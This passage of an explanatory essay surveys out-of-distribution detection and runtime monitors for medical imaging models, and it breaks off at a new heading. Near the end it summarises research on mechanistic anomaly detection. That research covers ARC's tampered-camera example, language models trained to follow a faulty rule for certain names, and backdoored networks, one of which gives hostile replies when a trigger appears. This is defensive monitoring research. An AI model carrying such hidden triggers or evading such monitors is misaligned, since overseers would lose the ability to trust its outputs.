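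Ahmed and Courville think researchers had neglected this when they designed their tests. Researchers typically train a model on photographs of ten kinds of object, then treat another collection of images as unfamiliar. Simple image statistics are enough to recognise some of these collections, such as photographs of house numbers. Another popular "unfamiliar" collection contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all in the training set too, so a detector can be marked correct for flagging a dog as unfamiliar when the model was trained on dogs. Ahmed and Courville recommend leaving each class out of training in turn and using it as the unfamiliar one. The camera and the method of collection then stay the same, and only the content changes.

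They also tried to make networks attend to content by giving them a second task, predicting each photograph's rotation. Classification accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.5% on one collection and from 85.5% to 89.0% on another, and the networks became better at detecting the missing classes. Orientation is part of appearance under the rule, so it seems learning about appearance can help a network with content.

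### When appearance destroys the answer

The rule assumes that the answer can still be worked out from the input after its appearance changes. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, and a fault blurs every scan into the same grey smear. Each scan still has a correct label in principle, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. But the best any model or radiologist can do is answer "no" every time, which is right for 80% of patients and misses every case of the disease. A better model wouldn't help, because the scans no longer contain the information needed to tell the patients apart.

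Milder damage can have the same effect on small findings. If a scan 512 pixels wide covers 36 centimetres, each pixel is about 0.7 millimetres across. At 32 pixels wide, each is about 11 millimetres across, and a lump 6 millimetres wide fills less than a quarter of one. The rule still seems defensible, on the grounds that such a change is no longer covariate shift because the image doesn't determine the answer as well as it did. But to apply the rule, the hospital then has to find out how much blur the task can withstand, rather than just note that a scan is blurred.

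An image can also lack a right answer when nothing in it is new. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe a model that distinguishes dogs from cats and receives a photograph containing one of each. A medical equivalent would be a scan of a patient with both pneumonia and cancer, given to a model that can return only one diagnosis. The argument for flagging new content, that no available answer is right, applies equally to these images.

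To see whether detectors cope with such cases, Guille-Escuret and colleagues assembled twelve collections covering five kinds of shift. These were new classes, deliberate tampering, computer-generated images, severe corruptions such as blur and noise, and photographs with two known objects. These are some of their AUROC figures for a vision transformer, a common type of image network:

| Detector | New classes | Corruptions | Two known objects |
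|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM, which combines internal features with the network's output | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis score, averaged over all layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The Mahalanobis score, at 0.26, usually rated photographs with two objects as more familiar than ordinary ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested photographs from the same source with only one known object, on which every detector performed close to chance. The second object therefore probably caused most of the effect, rather than some quirk of the source. A hospital that chose ViM for its excellent score on new classes would get worse performance on the other two kinds of shift.

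### One lesion, several lists of answers

Whether content counts as new also depends on how finely the developers divide the possible answers. Suppose the training scans include two types of lung cancer and many granulomas, which are harmless lumps that old infections leave behind. The hospital then scans a patient who has a hamartoma, a harmless lump of disorganised tissue in the lung, and the training scans included none of these.

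| Answers the model can give | Right answer for the hamartoma | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| lump, no lump | lump | tolerate |
| malignant, benign | benign | tolerate |
| adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, granuloma | none of them | flag |

The patient, the image and the training scans are the same in every row. The developers could switch from the last list to the one above it without retraining, by adding up the model's percentages. For example, the model might give 35% to each cancer and 30% to granuloma. A softmax detector would probably flag this scan because the top percentage is only 35%. If the developers merge the two cancers into "malignant", the same output becomes 70% malignant and 30% benign, and the scan may well pass. The list now includes the right answer, "benign", but the model gives "malignant" twice the confidence it gave either cancer before. A scan can therefore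 be unsafe to tolerate even when the right answer is on the list.

Some content falls between the classes a model was trained on. Ahmed and Courville mention the liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger. They think a model trained only on lions and tigers should split its confidence evenly between the two, but such cases are hard to collect for a test.

Researchers don't always use the list of answers to decide what counts as semantic shift. In one of their medical benchmarks, Gutbrod and colleagues have a model sort cells into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. They classify cells from other types of tumour, some of them from dogs, as semantic shift. By the strict definition these cells don't qualify, because all three answers still apply to them. A pathologist might still agree with Gutbrod and colleagues, because the model has never seen tissue of that kind.

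### A heap of small changes

Even with a fixed list of answers, an image can be more or less new. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found tests that treated "African elephant" as a familiar class and "African bush elephant" as an unfamiliar one. They compare the difficulty to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains you can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

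To apply the paradox to scans, imagine that a computer generates a series of them, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Scan 0 shows typical pneumonia and scan 1,000 shows a disease absent from training. No radiologist could notice the difference between one scan and the next.

1. Scan 0 does not show new content.
2. If one scan in the series does not show new content, neither does the next, since nobody can tell them apart.
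3. Therefore, after 1,000 applications of the second premise, scan 1,000 does not show new content.

The conclusion is false, although both premises look reasonable. Some philosophers reject the second premise and say there is a first scan with new content, even if nobody could identify it. Others say truth can come in degrees. If each application of the second premise is only 99.9% true, the small losses can add up over 1,000 steps until the premises no longer support the conclusion at all.

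A detector with a threshold divides the series at one point. If its score rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps and the threshold is 0.5, it passes scan 500 and flags scan 501. The hospital can defend this cutoff as convenient, but not as the point where the new disease begins. The same reasoning applies to a series of increasingly blurred scans, so tolerable blur has no natural cutoff either. The distinction is still useful, because scan 0 and scan 1,000 are clear cases, but it is unreasonable to expect the images themselves to determine the border.

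Long and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how far an image has shifted instead of debating whether it is OOD. For their IS-OOD benchmark, they used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and split the numbers it computes for each image into a content half and an appearance half. They learned the split from short texts in which they changed only the object or only the style. They then measured how far each of about 11.6 million photographs lay from the nearest training photographs in each half. This gave every photograph a grade from 1 to 8 for content and another for appearance, making 64 groups, though some were too small to use.

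They then tested eight detectors on these groups. The softmax method's AUROC rose by about 0.056 for each extra grade of new content, or nearly 0.4 over the whole range. Most of the other methods also improved clearly, but GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about 0.01 per grade. New appearance had a smaller effect and usually made detection worse. The softmax method lost about 0.02 per grade, perhaps because an unusual style makes it harder for a network to recognise the image's content.

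The pattern changed when Long and colleagues generated new images in 51 styles, including stained glass and paper cut-outs. The Mahalanobis score now rose by 0.029 per grade of new appearance and 0.027 per grade of new content, so once the style was strange enough, this detector responded to it about as strongly as to an unfamiliar object. Anthony and colleagues found a similar effect with the colour of ink on skin photographs.

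CLIP does not separate content from appearance perfectly. When Long and colleagues used only the appearance half to identify objects in ImageNet photographs, it was right only 7.3% of the time, but guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the appearance half still contains some information about content. The two kinds of shift also tend to occur together in real photographs. Of about 856,000 photographs in the highest grade for new content, only 898 were in the lowest grade for new appearance. The grades are still a more informative way to test detectors than a single list of "OOD images". A hospital that used them would have to choose the grade at which to call a radiologist.

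### Researchers disagree about new scanners

Researchers treat a new scanner in different ways, although it should be an easy case for the rule because it changes the image but not the patient.

OpenMIBOOD, by Gutbrod and colleagues, provides three benchmarks built from 14 collections of medical images. One uses cells on pathology slides, another surgical instruments, and the third brain scans. The team tested 24 detectors that work with an already trained network. In each benchmark, they divided the altered or unfamiliar images into those with familiar labels but a new appearance, those that are unfamiliar but similar to the training data, and those unrelated to it. The first group, which they call "covariate-shifted in-distribution", includes images from new scanners. They argue that, depending on the application, telling these images apart from familiar data "can be just as critical",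 although the group's name suggests that a system should accept them. Medical developers often have too little data to make a model robust to such a change, so they may do better to detect it.

Gutbrod and colleagues also had to decide how much a scan's appearance can change before it counts as unfamiliar. Their brain model was trained on T1-weighted MRI scans, in which the fluid around the brain is dark. They grouped T2-weighted scans, in which the fluid is bright, with scans from new scanners. But they counted CT scans of the same people as unfamiliar, even though the labels "Alzheimer's" and "normal" still apply, because a model trained on MRI could not be expected to classify CT reliably. Hong and colleagues had earlier objected that a strict reading of the rule would treat a CT scan like a low-contrast X-ray.

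If a detector followed the rule perfectly, its AUROC would be about 0.5 for images with only a new appearance and 1 for images with new content. The results look quite different:

| Detector | Cells: new slide scanners | Cells: other tumours or species | Brain: new scanner or T2-weighted MRI | Brain: stroke, tumour or CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
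| Softmax | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. Its AUROC on unfamiliar but similar images averaged 0.96 over the three benchmarks, and ViM came second at 0.81. Yet MDSEns detected a new slide scanner more reliably than new types of cell. It did particularly poorly on one set of cells from another type of tumour, whose images came from the same scanner and institution as the training images. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from detecting covariate shift, and they warn that its results may mislead. Its developers' method also uses unfamiliar examples to weight the layers, and a hospital might not have such examples.

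Detectors based on internal features did better on the medical images than those based only on the network's output, while the reverse held for ordinary photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep their features closer together. If so, the best detectors for medicine may also be the most likely to flag images from a new machine.

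In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) say that existing detectors are often too sensitive to be practical. They want theirs to tolerate ordinary differences between scanners but catch cases that could confuse a model for outlining lung tumours on CT, such as another lung disease or a scan sent to the wrong software.

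The detector feeds the features that the model computes in and around each outlined tumour into a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision rules. Developers train the forest on as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 scans of other kinds. These examples determine which differences it flags, so developers don't have to rely on distance from the training data to identify them.

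The version that Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend averages several forests. Its AUROC was 0.94 for scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs, 0.93 for chest scans from patients without COVID-19, and 1.00 for scans of kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. The last two are easy to detect because they show a different part of the body. The detector did much worse when the model had outlined only a small area, missing 69% of the scans with clots.

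Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested the forest on unfamiliar scanners by leaving all scans from one manufacturer out of its familiar examples and counting how many of them it then flagged. It flagged only 1.3% of the scans from GE machines and 2.5% of those from Siemens machines. But when they left out one group of reconstruction settings, which control how smooth or sharp the image is, it flagged 43% of the scans made with them. The margin of error is wide, from 15% to 71%, and they attribute the result to other differences that accompanied those settings. The result still suggests that a detector can flag few scans from a new manufacturer but many scans made with a different setting.

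Their detector also departs from the strict rule about content. If a patient has a clot and no tumour, the right output is an empty outline. The model gave one for 10% of the scans with clots and 32% of the scans from patients without COVID-19. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan regard this as the favourable outcome, but they also tried flagging every scan with an empty outline, because the model nearly always outlines something when a patient has lung cancer. This would flag some scans that the model got right, but a doctor might still welcome those flags, because a patient with a clot in the lung needs treatment.

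The two projects have different aims, and either policy can be sensible. Some pathology models perform almost as well on a new scanner, while De Fauw and colleagues' eye-scan system made many more wrong referrals on a new device. A hospital can't predict which of these will happen just from knowing that a scanner changes only the appearance of an image.

### Reporting the type of shift

Part of the disagreement arises because a flag is a single yes or no. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes also reporting the type of shift, since different types call for different responses. Engineers might clean up a noisy image, discard a corrupted one and retrain the model on a new kind of object. In the hospital, a technician could handle flags for changed image quality, and a radiologist could handle flags for an unfamiliar disease.

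A single score cannot distinguish new appearance from new content. Suppose each scan has two numbers, one measuring how unusual its appearance is and the other how unusual its content is, and the score is the distance from (0, 0). A scan from a new machine at (5, 0) and a scan of a new disease at (0, 5) both score 5. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves a general version of this. Unless the score almost always determines the whole image, there are two different unfamiliar distributions with exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data, so no test based on that score can tell any of the three apart.

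The proposed remedy, DISC, produces many numbers for each image. It adds noise to the image at several strengths, then cleans up each noisy version with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from familiar images. The numbers come from comparing the noisy and cleaned versions by their pixels, structure and texture. A second network learns to identify the type of shift from these numbers.

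With ImageNet as the familiar data and five kinds of unfamiliar image, DISC identified the correct kind 62% of the time, compared with 23% for the best single score and 34% for a combination of existing scores. On smaller photographs, DISC and the combination performed about equally, at 71.3% and 70.8%. DISC also needs more computing time than most detectors because it cleans up each image at many noise levels.

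These results are encouraging but fall short of what a hospital needs. Each "kind" in the tests was a particular collection or alteration, such as handwritten digits or mirrored photographs. A network that recognises handwritten digits has not necessarily learned to recognise new content in general. The network also needed labelled examples of every kind, and none of the images were medical. At 62% accuracy, more than a third of the reports would go to the wrong person.

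### The rule and the six inputs

For the hospital's pneumonia model, which answers only yes or no, the rule gives these results:

| Input | What is new | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 5 degrees | appearance | tolerate |
| Upside down | appearance | tolerate |
| Another manufacturer's machine | appearance | tolerate |
| Disease absent from training | content, if "no" is meant to reassure the doctor | flag, but tolerate if "no" means only "no pneumonia" |
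| Photograph of a cat | content, if the question assumes a chest scan | flag |
| Ordinary scan that the model misreads | nothing | tolerate |

The rule does well on the small rotation and the cat. It does worse on the upside-down scan, which most people would want the system to notice even though the diagnosis is unchanged. The hospital could check orientation separately, but that would mean flagging a change in appearance. The rule also passes the scan from another manufacturer's machine, whether or not the model can read it.

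The unfamiliar disease is the most important case because the rule was made for it. If "no" means only that the image does not show pneumonia, then "no" is also correct for the cat, and the rule never flags an image without pneumonia. Ahmed and Courville were therefore right to insist on a stated context. The developers have to write down which images the question applies to and what a doctor may conclude from each answer. If doctors will treat "no" as a sign that the lungs are healthy, neither answer is right for a scan showing another lung disease, so the system should flag it.

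No such statement helps when the model misreads an ordinary scan. The scan's appearance and content are both familiar, and the right answer is one of the two the model can give, but it gives the other.

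## Flagging the inputs on which the model fails

The misread scan needs a flag because the model gets it wrong, whatever the scan looks like. A hospital could apply the same rule to every input, flagging those the model gets wrong and accepting the rest.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues for flagging the inputs on which the model fails. It studies runtime monitors, programs that check a network's answers during use and reject the unsafe ones.

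### Model scope

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the true answer. The model's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

the set of all inputs on which the model is right. A perfect monitor passes every input in this set and rejects every other one. The scope belongs to one particular model. A second network will usually make different mistakes, even with the same training data, and so have a different scope.

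Guérin and colleagues see OOD detection as only a stand-in for finding errors. Researchers assume that a network will be right on inputs like its training data and wrong on others, so they look for unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong answers. The resulting flags can waste somebody's time when the model is right about an unfamiliar input, and can miss a dangerous answer when it is wrong about a familiar one.

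They brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles and gave them to a network trained on the originals, to show how hard it is to say when an input becomes unfamiliar.

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

At factor 2, accuracy has fallen by 13 points, but four in five answers are still right. If we flag these photographs as out-of-distribution, we reject many correct answers, but if we wait until factor 3, we accept many wrong ones. The network also misclassifies some of the original photographs and recognises some at factor 4. With model scope, we don't have to choose a brightness level, because whether a photograph is in scope depends on whether the network classifies it correctly.

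### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues then tested how good the stand-in is. They took three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to make a network fail. They tested each of the 27 pairs on two networks, which gave 54 tests.

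They simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging every image they knew came from the unfamiliar sets. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It caught an even smaller share when the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial, and it also rejected many correct answers.

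The brightness figures show how this happens. Suppose the network receives 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 brightened by a factor of 3. It misclassifies 63 of the originals and 448 of the brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector flags all the brightened photographs, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%. But 552 of its 1,000 flags are on photographs the network classified correctly.

In a hospital, an OOD detector would probably catch a much smaller share of the errors, because unfamiliar inputs are rarer there than in these tests. If the same network received 1,000 familiar images and 10 with new content, it would make 73 errors, and a perfect OOD detector would catch only the 10 on images with new content.

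The choice between detectors also depends on the goal. Guérin and colleagues ranked six monitors on all 54 tests by how well they picked out unfamiliar images and by how well they picked out errors, and the two rankings differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box that contains the training images' features and flags anything outside it. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in catching unfamiliar images. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best results in each test. A hospital could not do that in advance, so the comparison may not hold in practice.

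They also found a small improvement that follows from the definition. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the others in their class, which stretches the boxes. When the researchers left out the misclassified images, the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless flags.

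### Counting how much performance drops

Model scope treats every answer as right or wrong, but many medical models produce outputs that can be partly right, such as the outline of a tumour. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to these models. It uses the difference between a model's scores on two images as a kind of distance between them. Two scans that look nothing alike are at distance 0 if the model outlines both equally well, and a scan counts as abnormal only if it noticeably affects the model's performance. This also works for an unfamiliar disease, since the model's outline can still be right or wrong.

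They judge a detector by its expected performance drop:

EPD = average over unfamiliar scans of (S₀ − S(x)) × pass(x).

Here S₀ is the model's average score on familiar scans, S(x) is its score on scan x, and pass(x) is 1 if the detector passes x and 0 if it flags x. The threshold has to pass 95% of familiar scans, so a detector can't get a good result by flagging everything.

Suppose a model has an average Dice score of 0.80 on familiar scans, and four scans from a new machine get 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.05. The drops are 0, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.75, so the EPD with no detector is their average, 0.30. A detector that flags the two bad scans reduces the EPD to about 0.01, while one that flags the two good scans reduces it only to about 0.29. The FPR@95 is 50% for both detectors, because each lets through two of the four unfamiliar scans.

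Vasiliuk and colleagues applied the measure to one model that outlines lung nodules on CT and another that outlines a benign tumour of the hearing nerve on MRI. These are some of their results for a change of scanner:

| Task | Detector | AUROC | Expected drop in Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, CT | none | – | 0.32 |
| Lung nodules, CT | brightness histogram | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Lung nodules, CT | MOOD-1 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
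| Nerve tumour, MRI | none | – | 0.03 |
| Nerve tumour, MRI | model's uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Nerve tumour, MRI | brightness histogram | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On MRI, the histogram detector separated the two groups of scans perfectly, but the new scanner had lowered the model's performance by only 0.03 to begin with. On CT, the change of scanner lowered performance by about ten times as much. MOOD-1, a detector based on the winning entry in a competition, reduced this loss the most, although its AUROC was close to chance. It presumably flagged some of the scans on which the model did worst and passed many on which the model did well.

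They found a similar mismatch when they damaged familiar scans by varying amounts. The most lightly damaged scans were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6, but the model outlined them almost as well as before. A system could safely ignore such light damage, so the low AUROC alone is not a reason to build more sensitive detectors.

The EPD does not penalize unnecessary flags. A detector could flag all four scans in the example and get a perfect 0, even though the model handles two of them well. How to penalize such flags is a separate question.

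### What detectors measure instead

Researchers can count a model's errors in a test because they have the right answers. Nobody has those answers during use, so a detector must measure something else. Li and colleagues, who also doubt density-based detection, examined the two most common substitutes, distance in feature space and the model's uncertainty.

One test of distance used a network trained to tell cats, aeroplanes and trucks apart, which was right on 95% of test photographs. On photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had needed only features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those features with cats. A pneumonia model could have the same trouble with another lung disease if its features respond to any cloudy patch in the lung.

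A better distance formula would improve detection only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of photographs labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Real detectors don't have such labelled examples, so the classifier's result is a rough upper limit on their performance. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult collection of images of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

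Real detectors did worse than this, largely because they compare irrelevant features as well as relevant ones. In tests on four networks, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection of images gave worse results on others.

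Uncertainty measures did poorly at detecting unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet photographs and three unfamiliar collections. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for three related measures, so most of the unfamiliar photographs passed as familiar. On pictures of striped textures, the networks were about as confident as on familiar photographs, and detection was no better than chance.

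Networks were also unsure about some familiar photographs, especially those with several correct labels. Uncertainty separated these from ImageNet-OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues regard this as a confusion between two questions, which familiar label fits an input and whether the input comes from a familiar source. A network's doubt about the label is poor evidence that the source is unfamiliar.

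This criticism is weaker if flags are meant to catch errors. A network that gives two labels similar probabilities is more likely to choose the wrong one, so a flag may be useful even on a familiar photograph. Similarly, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another let through about 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, a source it was not trained on. The possible answers are the same for those pairs, so letting them through does no harm if the model classifies them correctly. The striped textures are a failure on either view, because "striped texture" is not one of the networks' possible labels.

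Li and colleagues also tried several popular remedies, one of which is to measure how much a model's answer would vary among the parameter settings that fit the training data. This kind of uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, because fewer settings still fit. A classifier trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would have almost no such uncertainty left, even though an aeroplane would still be unlike anything it was trained on. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data did make detection worse.

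Another remedy is to give the model an extra answer, "something else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with photographs of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This method could help a hospital with the mistakes it expects, such as scans of the wrong body part, but would be less useful against a disease nobody had thought of.

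### Generalising and detecting

A third remedy, outlier exposure, shows a more general difficulty. The network also trains on unrelated images, with a penalty that is smallest when it spreads its confidence evenly over all the classes for these images. With ten classes, the ideal response to an unrelated image is 10% for each.

Li and colleagues trained one type of network in this way on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It became better at detecting most kinds of new content, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on photographs of familiar objects that came from other collections or had added noise or fog. The network had learned to give low confidence to many images, including some it could otherwise have classified.

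They conclude that developers must choose between generalising to a shift and detecting it. Suppose a network computes exactly the same features for a scan and a grainier copy. It then gives the same answer for both, and any detector score calculated from those features is also the same. Developers who have made a model ignore grain in this way therefore cannot use its features to detect grain.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the flag is for. If the model is still right on the grainy scan, a system meant to catch errors has nothing to flag. A hospital that also wants to know about new machines can use a separate program, which doesn't have to share the model's features. The problem is more serious when the network ignores a difference that matters, as it did with the cats and dogs, because its answer is then wrong and its features contain little sign of the mistake.

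Vasiliuk and colleagues found a case in which training a model to generalise worked better than detecting unfamiliar inputs. Without a detector, their lung nodule model marked an average of 1.5 more false nodules on unfamiliar scans than on familiar ones. After they retrained it with extra variation, such as added noise and missing slices, it marked 7.0 fewer on unfamiliar scans than the original model had on familiar ones. Adding any of seven detectors made this figure worse.

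Part of that last result comes from the measure, which counts a flagged scan as 0 and so gives no credit for scans on which the model does better than expected. A low number of false nodules also doesn't show that the model found the real ones. Still, the AUROC barely changed for most of the detectors, so anyone looking only at detection scores would have missed the improvement.

### A definition that needs the answer

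An obvious objection to model scope is that the hospital needs the true answer to apply it, and if it had the true answer, it wouldn't need the model. If a perfect monitor rejects a "no" from a yes-or-no model, for example, the right answer must be "yes". The monitor and the model together would always give the right diagnosis, so building a perfect monitor is at least as hard as solving the diagnosis.

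Guérin and colleagues use the definition to evaluate monitors, which avoids most of the problem. Researchers have test images with known answers, so they can easily count how many errors each monitor catches. Medicine often works this way. A biopsy can define who has cancer, and doctors can judge a blood test against biopsies without doing a biopsy on every patient.

An imperfect monitor can also be useful even if it can't supply the right answer. Suppose a model misreads 60 of 1,000 scans, and a monitor flags 100 scans, 30 of which the model misread. The model's answer on each flagged scan is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the monitor can't correct it. But a radiologist who reviews the 100 flagged scans will see 30 of the 60 errors. Such figures come from labelled scans, though, and a monitor that works on those may do worse on a kind of scan that nobody has collected.

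A second objection is that the scope changes whenever developers retrain the model. Given the same 1,000 scans, two versions could each misread 60 and have no errors in common, so a monitor that worked well for the old version might miss most of the new one's mistakes. The hospital would have to retest the monitor after every update.

That is a drawback, but the alternative is to keep flagging scans that the model now reads correctly. A sensible system would have flagged most scans from the second type of eye scanner before De Fauw and colleagues retrained their model for it, and few afterwards. Retraining often involves new data, so a definition based on the training distribution would change too.

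### Right for a bad reason

A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose it labels a scan from a new machine "pneumonia" because of the grain that machine leaves in the image, and the patient happens to have pneumonia. The scan counts as within the model's scope because the answer is right, but the next patient scanned on that machine may be healthy and get the same answer for the same reason.

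A model that guesses between two answers has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, so a modest test would expose it. A model that relies on the wrong feature can keep being right for much longer if that feature usually accompanies the disease. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained would have looked sound in any test on X-rays from the two sources of its training data, but it did worse on X-rays from a third.

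In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a system should look at how the model arrives at its answer. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. A robber could leave a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the predicted pictures would look the same. Christiano suggests finding the normal explanation for the model's prediction and then checking whether it still holds in a new case. An ordinary-looking input can fail this check if the model handles it in an unusual way, and a strange input can pass.

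Suppose a hospital model's pneumonia score is the sum of two parts, one that responds to cloudy patches in the lung and one that responds to grain in the image. Grain never varied in the training scans, so all the variation in the score came from cloudiness. A new scan scores 3 points above average, with 0.5 from cloudiness and 2.5 from grain. Cloudiness explains only a sixth of the difference, so the system flags the scan, even if the patient has pneumonia.

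The system also needs a way to decide which causes are normal. Suppose three causes account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe, and the owner believes that tampering accounts for at most 1%. The first two causes are too common to be tampering, but the third could be, so ARC's cautious approach is to flag any new case that depends on the third alone.

Christiano admits that this may also flag good answers. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, and the model then plans a clever defence against a real robber, the diamond stays safe for a new reason. The system might flag the defence as it would flag tampering. It could likewise flag a medical model for correctly using a sign of disease it had not relied on before. Christiano suggests ways to avoid this, but they depend on a precise account of what it means to explain a model's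 behaviour, which ARC did not yet have.

The limits of current tools for looking inside networks are another obstacle. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a widely used family of methods can identify which features are active when a network processes an input, but not which mechanisms are. This kind of detection requires identifying the mechanisms, although people may not have to understand what each one does.

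### Two tests of the proposal

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors only to easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on harder questions from both groups.

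A Mahalanobis score on the models' internal features had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Results varied widely by task. For Llama, the detectors averaged about 0.9 or better on arithmetic but were close to chance on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts. No detector worked for every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues think both the methods and the tests need to improve before anyone uses the detectors where the stakes are high.

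One of their comparisons includes questions on which the faulty rule gives the correct answer. The Mahalanobis score did slightly better on these than on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer (for Mistral, 0.83 versus 0.79). So a detector can flag an answer reached in an unusual way even when the answer is right.

It is less clear whether the detector responded to the faulty reasoning or to the type of name in the question. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with 32, so that detectors could not simply learn to recognise "Alice", most tasks became harder, some much harder.

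In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many slightly altered copies of a network and measure how each alteration changes the loss on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the network uses the same parts to process two inputs, its losses on them should rise and fall together.

Suppose four alterations change the loss on a trusted scan by +2, −2, +1 and −1. If they change the loss on a new scan by +4, −4, +2 and −2, the correlation is 1, and the network is probably processing both scans the same way. If the changes on the new scan are instead +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the trusted scan doesn't help explain the network's answer on the new one. The method calculates the loss on the new scan as if the network's answer were correct, so it doesn't need the true answer.

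Keenan and colleagues mostly tested this on backdoors, where someone has trained a network to change its behaviour when a hidden trigger appears. For image networks, they scored each defence on both the attacks it blocked and the accuracy it lost, with 0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect defence. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These results use the threshold that gave the highest score. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

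The results on language models were stronger. One model gave hostile responses whenever a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected these responses with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for a Mahalanobis score.

The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is preliminary. In one network trained on animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers formed their own groups, separate from familiar images. None of the main experiments used medical scans. The method also needs much more computation than an ordinary detector and requires trusted examples on which the network is right for good reasons.

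That last requirement limits which bad reasons the method can detect. A backdoor is unusual because it is designed to do nothing on clean inputs. But a pneumonia model that relies on signs of which hospital took the X-ray may do so on every training image, including the trusted ones. The bad reason would then be part of the model's normal behaviour, so the method would have no basis for flagging it.

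### The six inputs by model scope

| Input | Verdict | How the hospital could find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 5 degrees | tolerate, unless the model is now wrong | rotate labelled scans |
| Upside down | tolerate, unless the model is now wrong | turn labelled scans upside down |
| Another manufacturer's machine | flag only the scans that the model misreads | collect diagnosed scans from the machine |
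| Disease absent from training | flag a "yes"; tolerate a "no" if it means only "no pneumonia" | collect scans of that disease, if anyone thinks of it |
| Photograph of a cat | flag, if the question assumes a chest scan | no test needed |
| Ordinary scan that the model misreads | flag | only by estimating how often such errors occur |

This definition is the first to require a flag for the misread scan. It is also the first to allow different verdicts for two patients scanned on the same new machine, which seems right if the model can read one scan and not the other. But like the rule about new content, it doesn't flag an upside-down scan that the model reads correctly.

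Christiano's proposal would probably flag different inputs. If the model used its usual method and missed a faint pneumonia, the proposal would not flag the scan, because the model's reasons were normal. It would flag a scan from the new machine if the model had relied on the grain, even when the answer was right.

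## Flagging what has not been tested

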